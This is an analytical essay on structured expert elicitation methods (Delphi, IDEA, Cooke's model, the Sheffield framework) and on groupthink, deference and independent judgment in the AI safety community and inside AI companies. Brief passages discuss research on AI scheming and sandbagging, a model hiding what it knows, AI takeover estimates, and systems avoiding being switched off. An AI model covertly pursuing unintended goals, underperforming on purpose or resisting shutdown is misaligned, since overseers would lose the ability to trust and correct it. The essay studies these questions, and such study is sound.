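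The facilitator decides when the answers have settled and what the panel reads. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a textbook chapter, makes the facilitator responsible for passing on important information, since the experts never meet. If one of ten panellists describes evidence from a trench and the facilitator shortens it to "one panellist cites recent fieldwork", the other nine learn almost nothing from it.

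Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. The experiments therefore support collecting private estimates before and after people exchange reasons, but give little basis for preferring written exchanges to spoken ones.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA lets the experts talk to one another between two private estimates. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, trace it to requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. They describe four steps:

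1. *Investigate.* The experts clarify what each question means, then answer alone. For a quantity, each gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. *Discuss.* The experts see how their answers compare and talk them over with a facilitator, who does not try to bring them to agreement.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second answer, again in private.
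4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second answers by a formula.

In the first step, IDEA asks for the limits before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. Organisers also hold back past data until after the first round, because experts might anchor on them. The discussion is meant to bring out private information, and it also helps catch differences in how experts read the same question, which are common. Because the second answer is also private, nobody has to concede or defend a point in front of colleagues.

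Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole sequence with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which estimated fourteen quantities that reef monitoring programmes would later measure. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and second-round estimates were more accurate than first-round ones. Because all eight groups followed the same protocol, it is unclear how much of the improvement between rounds came from discussion and how much from making a second attempt. Much of the groups' advantage over individuals came simply from averaging different people's answers.

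### Cooke's classical model

In their basic form, Delphi and IDEA give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke objected that some experts are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty, and that organisers can identify them. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience and peer recommendations did not predict how well people judge under uncertainty.

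In the classical model, which Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert answers the questions of interest along with about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers only the organiser knows. For every question, the expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

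Her *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match these shares at least as poorly as she did. With *N* test questions, observed shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the organiser calculates 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The true answers fall into the first expert's four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second expert is overconfident and sets his limits too close together, so his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 and his score is 0.002. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, the first would get more than a hundred times his weight.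 Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

The weight given to the woman with the trench would then depend on how well her ranges matched the answers to the test questions, regardless of how far her estimates were from her colleagues'.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the weights in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but less well calibrated on the questions used for checking.

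Cooke's model depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Seismologists can be tested on how hard past earthquakes shook particular sites, but nobody can write ten such questions about AI catastrophes. The experts also do not normally debate their answers, so an assumption they all share goes unchallenged unless a test question exposes it.

### The Sheffield framework

Statisticians led by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley at the University of Sheffield developed a framework that, by contrast, ends with the group agreeing on a single probability distribution. It begins with a dossier of the relevant evidence, so that no expert argues from facts the others have never seen. After some training, each expert privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles. The facilitator then shows everyone the results and leads a discussion.

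The facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would think after hearing the discussion, which is the question the pig-protein panel answered. The experts don't have to hold that view themselves. The facilitator then draws the distribution and describes its consequences, such as a one in twenty chance that the figure exceeds some value, and the group adjusts the distribution until they seem right.

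The argument for this last step is that experts can judge the reasons behind each estimate, which a formula cannot do. The seismologists could decide that the trench deserves far more than a tenth of the weight, or that it shows only a landslide. The objection is that the pressure to agree returns just when the group settles its answer. Hemming and colleagues criticise bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for asking experts to reach consensus with little or no advice on how to do so. The Sheffield framework does give such advice, and if organisers publish the private estimates beside the agreed distribution, outsiders can see how far the discussion moved people. But researchers have tested the framework's results against known answers much less than those of Cooke's method, so the case for it rests mainly on the reasons for each step.

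### Appointing someone to disagree

These procedures can bring out existing disagreement. When the private estimates are almost identical, an organiser may want to create some, for example by appointing a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against the favoured view whatever she thinks of it. The Catholic Church had an official argue against candidates for sainthood from 1587 to 1983, and Janis recommended the practice as a defence against groupthink.

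The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned role would have the same effect as real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments. In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low sum. The messages they received were scripted, and in some groups one "member" argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for them. Participants who thought the dissent was real considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

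The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the others didn't know, one who privately agreed with the majority, and one who believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Only the groups with a real dissenter came up with more solutions to a management problem. A devil's advocate had no such effect even when she believed her position and everyone knew she did.

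Since the real dissenter was also following a script, the difference must have come from what the listeners believed about her. Nemeth suggests that people don't try to persuade someone who is only playing a part, and so never have to reconsider their own position. The experiments counted thoughts and solutions but did not test whether groups judged more accurately. Role-play also has some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that simply followed an expert's recommendation. A 2002 study of 201 employees and managers by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for supporting evidence.

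A *red team* is a group that the organisers assign to attack a plan or a system. Nemeth has the same doubt about red teams as about devil's advocates, but it applies less when the team can produce something its colleagues can check. If a red team breaks into a computer network, it has shown that the network is insecure, whether or not its members sincerely believed so. A team that has only arguments, for example that a forecast is too optimistic, is much closer to a devil's advocate.

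### Estimating the steps of an AI-enabled attack

Since 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have used IDEA to turn the results of AI tests into estimates of harm. They divide an attack into steps, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given level of skill would help with each.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with twenty invited specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Seven answered every question, and the organisers dropped two people's answers after finding that they had misunderstood the questions. For each of five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware with help from an AI system that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The organisers told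 them to assume that the chance without AI was 25 percent. The experts worked alone for seven and a half minutes, saw one another's estimates and discussed them for five, then had two and a half minutes to revise.

The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 percent for the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of the variation was between the two groups the organisers had formed. One group decided that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill, while the other decided that performance on tidy puzzles is a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware.

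The published answers to the fourth puzzle show how this happened. Three people in one group first wrote 55, 40 and 60 percent, and after discussion wrote 60, 55 and 60. Two people in the other group first wrote 35 and 32, and then both wrote 33. Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. This looks like group polarization, although with five people it could be chance. By then the groups had discussed three similar puzzles, so even the "private" first estimates were partly shaped by earlier conversations.

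*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the full version of SaferAI's approach, recommends keeping the same experts for every part of a model, because estimating one part helps with the others. This is sensible, but it makes the experts' judgments somewhat less independent after the first question. Using two groups at least exposed the disagreement about whether the puzzles are relevant, which a single group might have settled early, either way.

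Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave participants more time in the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to estimate the parts of one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. An expert might have to give 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason. Between rounds, the experts discussed one another's estimates and reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

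The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that a step would succeed. To keep this disagreement in the result, Murray and colleagues used a simulation that picks one expert at random, uses that expert's figures for every step, and repeats this many times, so the final distribution covers the whole range of views. They also checked whether experts who were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they thought a reasonable person would. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts. The woman with the trench would do badly on this measure, because she is far from the average and has good reason to be confident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes everyone has equal access to the evidence.

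The panel of nine was small, and the procedure took so much work that the researchers did not repeat it for their other eight scenarios. For those, they used five simulated experts, each the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to take on a different professional background, and had one human expert check for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities came within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but their agreement is weak evidence because they all share the same training. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

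*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same approach for biological weapons. It recommends that panels combine biosecurity specialists with experts in biological weapons and defence, because each group can judge a different part of the path to an attack. Biologists have no equivalent of the decades of recorded incidents against which cybersecurity experts can check their intuitions. This makes expert judgment more necessary, but it leaves organisers little material for the test questions that Cooke's model needs.

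### Confidence in a developer's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Delphi to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. One part might be a developer's claim that it would take a model offline within a day of learning that it was dangerous. Whether its executives would really do so is a matter of judgment.

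The panel in their trial consisted of fifty copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, playing forty professional roles such as economist or policy analyst, with no human experts. Between rounds, each copy saw the average, the spread and the other copies' answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions that had already resolved, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

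Using Delphi on copies of one model is odd, because the method is meant to combine what different people know. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the fifty would be worth about three independent judges. The final average also gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less from round to round, which rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge. Barrett and colleagues value the method mainly because others can repeat and inspect it, and they suggest that panels mixing humans and models might do better.

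They looked at a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 percent in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Seven parts at 95 percent each would give only 70 percent. On any panel, human or artificial, an expert whose 99.3 percent confidence is justified will still be wrong about once in 143 such judgments, so it would take hundreds of test questions to distinguish that expert from a slightly overconfident one.

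Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers bring in outsiders to look for flaws in the argument. A panel that carefully estimates the probabilities of seven steps will still be overconfident if the argument needs an eighth, and the people who wrote the argument are badly placed to notice the omission.

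## How independent are judgments within the AI safety community?

Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws in a developer's safety argument. That helps only if the outsiders don't share the developer's assumptions, which is hard to ensure in a field as small as AI safety. If forty AI safety researchers agree that advanced AI could escape human control, someone outside the field needs to know whether that counts as forty independent judgments or, if their errors are correlated, only three or four.

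In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of circles interested in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and in threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting members and producing claims about AI reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research conduct, cites the study as a warning about heavy reliance on trust and reputation. But every science has its own training, jargon and meeting places. The study describes how ideas spread among members but doesn't measure how far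 one member's errors predict another's.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that the field is more closed than most. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them work with, live with and date one another. Much of their funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving deserves some credit for funding criticism of its own network, but the funding also means that Transformer is not entirely an outsider.

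Members of such a community could come to agree for at least four reasons:

1. *Shared evidence.* They have all seen the same public results.
2. *Shared authors.* They have absorbed the arguments of the same few people.
3. *Selection.* They joined because they already agreed.
4. *Social pressure.* They fear losing friends, standing or work if they disagree.

Only social pressure is groupthink in Janis's sense, though the other three also correlate people's errors. An anonymous ballot protects dissenters who are afraid to speak openly, but it does nothing about the other three.

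### Shared evidence

If public evidence explains the agreement, opinions should change when the evidence does, including among people with no ties to the community. Some of this has happened. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded worries about AI and human survival as "very fringe". As powerful AI came to seem more plausible, computer science departments took up safety research, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Jobs and grants may explain part of that rise.

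Shared evidence can mislead everyone at once, even people who never talk to each other. Daniel Filan, a researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), recalled the excitement over AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Many people then expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo. Now they expect it to resemble a language model, and Filan wonders whether they are making the same mistake.

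Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubted that evidence could explain how the community's opinions had moved. In an online discussion in 2020, he recalled that about three years earlier many effective altruists had thought the risk very high and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can do) to arrive soon and suddenly. Milder views had since spread, yet people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and some had. The community had therefore either been slow to reach the right views or recently moved to wrong ones. Garfinkel was unsure what had happened but thought there had been "too much epistemic deference". He added that the community might still have set the right priorities.

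A colleague replied that, as he remembered it, few of the people he knew had changed their minds. Instead, younger researchers had arrived with different views, and some had become prominent. At first he attributed their views to their training in machine learning, but one of them, Rohin Shah, corrected him. Shah said that he and others had trained in something else and had moved to machine learning because they disagreed with the older approach. If this account is right, the average opinion shifted mostly because the membership changed, so the shift is a poor guide to how the evidence changed.

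### Shared authors

Almost everyone in the AI safety community has a forecast of when AGI will arrive, known as their "timelines", but few have worked one out themselves, so many of these forecasts are probably borrowed. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke wrote that he suspected people were treating one another's forecasts as separate judgments when they were all relying on the same ten or so people.

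Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, and a well-informed friend says 70 percent. If you treat her figure as new evidence and trust it fully, your odds rise from 1:1 to 7:3, which is 70 percent. If four more friends say 70 percent and you assume each has separate evidence, you multiply the odds by 7/3 four more times and reach almost 99 percent. But if all five took the figure from the same report, you should have stopped at 70 percent.

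Clarke then ran a survey, in which 91 users of two online forums named the people whose timelines they relied on most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated when companies could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI system. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Behind them were four people:

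- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress;
- Paul Christiano, a safety researcher;
- Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy;
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to found the field.

The organisers also tried counting Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one source, because they thought their views rested on similar assumptions.

The survey supports Clarke's guess about the number of outside sources but is less clear about how many people think for themselves. Many respondents said they relied on their own view, but the community admires people who have one, and the organisers accepted that this could have biased even anonymous answers. Respondents were volunteers, and nobody told them how much thought a view needed before it counted as their own.

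People also disputed the forecasts that others relied on. One commenter on Clarke's post argued that Cotra's method, applied to past problems such as matching the vision of primates, would have greatly overestimated the computing power required. Another defended it as the best public model by many measures, but agreed that its estimates were several orders of magnitude too high. People who adopted Cotra's dates could have read these objections on the same forums, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

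Deference does more damage when people misunderstand the views they defer to. Garfinkel thought people had often underestimated how uncertain, and how optimistic, prominent members of the community were. The colleague who answered him remembered people in 2016 and 2017 poring over brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while, the people around him worried that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" without knowing which people or how short, so they had no way to check the judgment.

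### Selection

Suppose a thousand students read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, and fifty find it so convincing that they change careers to work on AI safety. A survey of the field five years later would show near-complete agreement among the fifty that the danger is serious, but it would leave out the other 950, who work in other fields. The result would be the same whether the fifty were the most perceptive readers or the most easily persuaded.

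Self-selection also affects expert opinion in other fields. In a 2009 survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15 percent of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments better, but believers are also more likely to choose the specialty.

The best data on how people enter AI safety come from Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a member of its staff, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without a list to choose from, 60 percent named at least one programme that her team was funding. The table shows some of the most common answers.

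| Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |

The funder ran the survey to evaluate its own grants and chose whom to ask, so these figures probably overstate its role in the wider field. They still show that many members entered the field through the same few routes. No single author dominates the list, which is weak evidence against the idea that everyone is repeating Yudkowsky. But the organisers of university groups have usually read him, so he may have influenced their members indirectly.

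The essay also describes how some people entered the community, which shows how hard it is to separate the causes. One person decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, before he knew that anyone worked on the problem, which is pure selection. Another already thought superintelligence would be frightening when he joined a reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends. He grew more convinced of the urgency as language models improved. His prior belief, his friends and the public evidence all influenced him in the same direction, and he could hardly say how much each contributed. A third left a workshop persuaded that AI safety mattered but doubtful about theoretical research on it, so these events don't always produce agreement with the hosts.

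Surveys of current members can't measure selection, because that requires recording people's views before they join and following both those who leave and those who stay.

### Social pressure

The best-known charge of groupthink concerns research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They point out that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. They add that these authors belong to a "tight-knit community" that has argued that AI more capable than humans may be near, so the risk of bias and groupthink is "ever-present".

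The ape language research went wrong because researchers shared a method. Trainers reported impressive signing without noticing that they were prompting the animals. Asking more trainers would not have helped, since they were likely to make the same mistake. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, at first an enthusiast, discovered the problem by reviewing video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counting how many of the signs were prompted.

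Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of proper comparisons. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The result could show that models can hide what they know, or only that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that every paper has these faults, and they think the risk from scheming deserves serious study.

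Their evidence supports the charge of weak methods much better than the charge of groupthink. They didn't measure how much authorship overlaps, or show that researchers outside the community ran better experiments on the same question. Haste could explain a missing control condition as well as groupthink could. They also suggest that researchers who are worried about AI will tend to read too much into worrying behaviour. People bring that bias with them when they join the community, so it would persist even if they never met.

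Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on four of the papers, welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need good controls. He rejected the complaint that researchers describe models as if they had beliefs and aims. He also argued that a single example can be enough to refute a claim such as "this model always follows its rules". His reply is what Longino would want to see, but one polite reply is little evidence of what a junior researcher would risk by writing the same critique.

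The closeness that Transformer describes gives people a reason to keep quiet, but doesn't show that they do. Career advice within the community provides some evidence. A comment on *Independent impressions*, a post discussed below, suggests that people should follow the view they reach after weighing others' opinions if, for example, they can get a job on the fashionable problem but not on the one that seems most useful to them. Someone who takes that advice is responding to which jobs are available, but the people who hire her may count her as another person who agrees with them.

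People can also stay silent for more ordinary reasons. The colleague who answered Garfinkel had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, and had never discussed the disagreement with them. He didn't mention fear. In his experience, people had tried for years to resolve such disagreements and failed, and some had stopped trying.

Deutsch and Gerard measured social pressure by comparing the answers people gave face to face with those they gave anonymously. Someone could do the same with AI safety researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Social pressure is the most frequently alleged of the four causes, though it has the least direct evidence.

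### How much members disagree

Very strong pressure to agree should make opinions in the field similar. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. The table counts the interviewees who took a clear side. The rest didn't necessarily disagree, because not every interview covered every subject.

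| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be much like today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will be very fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Developers should slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |

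Some of these differences are fundamental. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and worried more that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she put at about 5 percent. Alex Turner thought that takeover stories relied on outdated assumptions, because language models had proved good at interpreting what people mean. He could imagine an AI taking over only if a human told it to.

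The sample limits what these counts can show. McLean looked for diverse opinions, which widens the spread. But everyone he asked was at least partly persuaded that AI threatens humanity's survival, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which holds some of the field's gloomiest views, so the sample lacks both ends of the range of opinion. He also asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. That may be why he found more division than outsiders see, since they mostly hear opinions that people have already adjusted to fit one another's.

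When he asked the interviewees what mistakes the community had made, they again disagreed. But "being too insular" and "not enough independent thought" were among the most common themes, and critics who see the community as a bubble make the same complaint.

Numerical estimates differ even more. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. The median of the 44 answers was 30 percent, and individual answers ranged from close to 0 to close to 100. McLean cites a larger survey of 2,704 machine learning researchers, most of them outside the safety community, who gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. The questions differ, so the gap between 30 and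 5 is only a rough guide to how much the two groups disagree. Such a gap could arise because people who are more worried about AI are more likely to join the safety community, but it could also arise because people who study a danger come to understand it better.

A wide spread of estimates is good evidence against strong pressure to conform across the community as a whole. Smaller circles may still hold uniform views, and Clarke worried about groups of friends drifting towards the same timelines for no good reason. A wide spread also doesn't rule out a shared error. Forty people whose estimates run from 2 to 90 percent may all rely on the same mistaken premise about how AI systems acquire goals, and differ only in how much weight they give it.

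### Are the sceptics more independent?

Critics have examined the independence of people who worry about AI risk much more closely than the independence of people who dismiss it. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on harms AI is already causing. No survey like Clarke's seems to have asked sceptics whom they defer to.

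The same four causes could be at work among sceptics. Selection certainly is, since sceptics who become convinced leave the group. Many people who find the subject silly never write about it, so published criticism also comes from an unusual minority. Pressure is plausible too. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' old attitude towards safety researchers to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". That suspicion lets people reject a conclusion without examining the argument, and it presumably made academics wary of taking up the subject.

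Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. People who are worried read about the subject, and people who read the community's essays learn its vocabulary whether or not its arguments are sound, so the survey does not establish that the sceptics are simply uninformed.

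Academic sceptics have the advantage of being spread over many more universities, countries and funders than the AI safety community, so they probably share fewer sources. But independence is useful only if each person knows something about the question. A thousand machine learning researchers who have each thought about AI catastrophe for five minutes may be quite independent, but their average judgment could still be worse than that of forty people who have argued about it for ten years.

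Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that critics could also accuse researchers on the social harms of AI of selective reporting, but they think the gap between what happened and what people reported is most typical of work on scheming. Their paper has twelve authors, who all work for the same institute, and it first appeared as a preprint, like many of the papers they criticise.

Members of the worried community can also depend on sceptics by moving their opinions away from those of the sceptics, which one commentator on Clarke's argument called "anti-deference". For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current methods cannot lead to AGI, and nobody they respect takes him seriously, they may become more confident that AGI is near.

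### Stating one's own impression

One way the community guards against borrowed opinions is to distinguish two kinds of belief. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an *independent impression* as roughly what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy they are. An *all-things-considered belief* is what you believe after giving other people's opinions their due weight. Aird recommends keeping track of both and feeling free to report the impression, even when it differs from what better-informed people think. *Independent impression*, an entry in an online reference work for effective altruists, notes that writers such as Katja Grace and Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction around 2017.

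Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal would separately put the chance of some disaster at 60, 10 and 10 percent, for an average of 27. Ana speaks first and says 60. Ben averages her figure with his own and says 35. Cal averages both of their stated figures with his own 10 and also says 35. A listener who averages the three answers gets 43 percent. That average gives Ana's initial estimate two thirds of the weight, Ben's two ninths and Cal's one ninth, although each person acted reasonably and nobody felt any pressure. If all three had given their initial estimates before hearing the others, the listener would have got 27 percent, and each of them could still have revised their view afterwards.

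Clarke asks only that someone who hasn't had time to form an impression say so and name the source, for example "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". In the example with five friends, the listener would have stopped at 70 percent if they had heard this.

However, "independent impressions" are less independent than the name suggests. By Aird's definition, an impression may take account of other people's reasons, as long as it ignores the mere fact that they hold their views. Two people convinced by the same Yudkowsky essay can both honestly report an independent impression, and their errors will still be correlated. Reporting independent impressions keeps people from copying each other's conclusions, but it does not remove the effects of shared evidence, shared arguments and selection.

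Even adopting someone else's arguments can be a form of deference. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that people who hear a detailed argument feel they are weighing the evidence themselves, when someone else has already chosen which evidence reaches them. A student who reads twenty essays on AI risk, all recommended by the same reading group, is relying on the group's organisers for the other side's arguments.

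People also disagree about whether to act on their own impressions or their all-things-considered beliefs. The argument for all-things-considered beliefs is that they are more likely to be true. But if everyone acts on much the same view, they will all prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. If researchers follow their own impressions, they will spread their projects across scenarios in roughly the way a combined forecast would, much as Solomon wanted scientists to spread their effort over rival theories. They also understand their own reasons better than anyone else's.

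### When deference is reasonable

In late 2025 this became a dispute about the community's history. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked at MIRI, wrote that when people asked him in 2016 why he was studying decision theory, the theory of rational choice, he gave a long justification. He wished he had said that he was studying it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and also because he found it interesting and knew some mathematics. He thought that because many people copied Yudkowsky's priorities, the field had put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI, which he called a correlated failure.

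Benson-Tilsen accepted that people have to defer on some questions, since nobody can become an expert on everything that matters to them. He wanted them to say that they are deferring, and to whom, so that a critic could argue with that person instead of with something "everyone" believes. He thought this applied to the belief that AGI is less than ten years away, which guides most of the field's money and effort but which he considered less of a consensus than it looks.

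Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the same forums, objected that this excused people too easily. He had criticised some of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments at the time, and he thought the mistakes were already visible. He argued that someone planning a career in AI risk can study the main strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that any one of those questions could take a career, and that a newcomer has to start somewhere. He agreed that deferring to Yudkowsky had done harm, and said he had told dozens of newcomers to do less of it. He also barred Dai from commenting on his posts because he thought Dai kept misreading him, and other readers defended Dai. The argument took place in public, which counts in the community's favour, but it involved the kind of friction that can discourage people from joining in.

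Both were partly right, because what is best for each member can be bad for the group. Suppose eleven newcomers are each right with probability 0.6, like the voters in the jury example, and can copy an expert who is right with probability 0.7. Each newcomer who copies the expert improves her own chances, but if all eleven do, their majority is right with probability 0.7, below the 0.75 they would reach by judging separately.

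This calculation helps Dai only if the newcomers' own judgments are better than chance and their errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who learned the subject from the same reading list. If both conditions hold, the group can have both benefits as long as each newcomer records what she thought before hearing the expert's answer, even if she copies the expert when she has to act.

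## Can dissent be voiced and heard inside AI companies?

A newcomer who records her own view before deferring to an expert has preserved some evidence, but it changes nothing unless someone with authority takes notice. In a large AI company, the researchers who test a new model are seldom the executives who decide whether to release it. What the researchers know can fail to affect the decision in three ways:

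1. *Silence.* An employee knows something relevant and doesn't say it.
2. *Neglect.* She says it, but the people who decide never seriously consider it.
3. *Commercial overruling.* They consider it, think she may be right, and go ahead because stopping would cost too much.

Janis's theory explains why dissenters stay silent, which he attributed to self-censorship and pressure on them. It also partly explains why warnings are neglected, since the groups he studied explained them away. It doesn't cover executives who overrule a warning and accept the danger for the sake of revenue, because they may have appraised the alternatives quite realistically. They would learn nothing new from a secret ballot, so a remedy has to change their incentives or give someone else, such as a regulator, a say in the decision.

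Executives may also weigh an employee's warning and reject it for good reasons, though to her this may feel the same as being ignored. Longino's requirement that a community respond to criticism offers a rough test, since executives who have considered an objection should be able to answer it. AI executives often answer that a slowdown would let Chinese companies overtake American ones. That may be an honest judgment about safety, but it also protects their revenue, so outsiders have trouble telling which motive is at work.

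### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, a May 2024 article in Transformer, notes that several employees known for concern about safety apparently did not sign. The signatures are weak evidence of what each signer thought about Altman, because people signed while watching the count rise, and many had money at stake in a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. When investigators later examined the affair, employees had no confidential way to give them information, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

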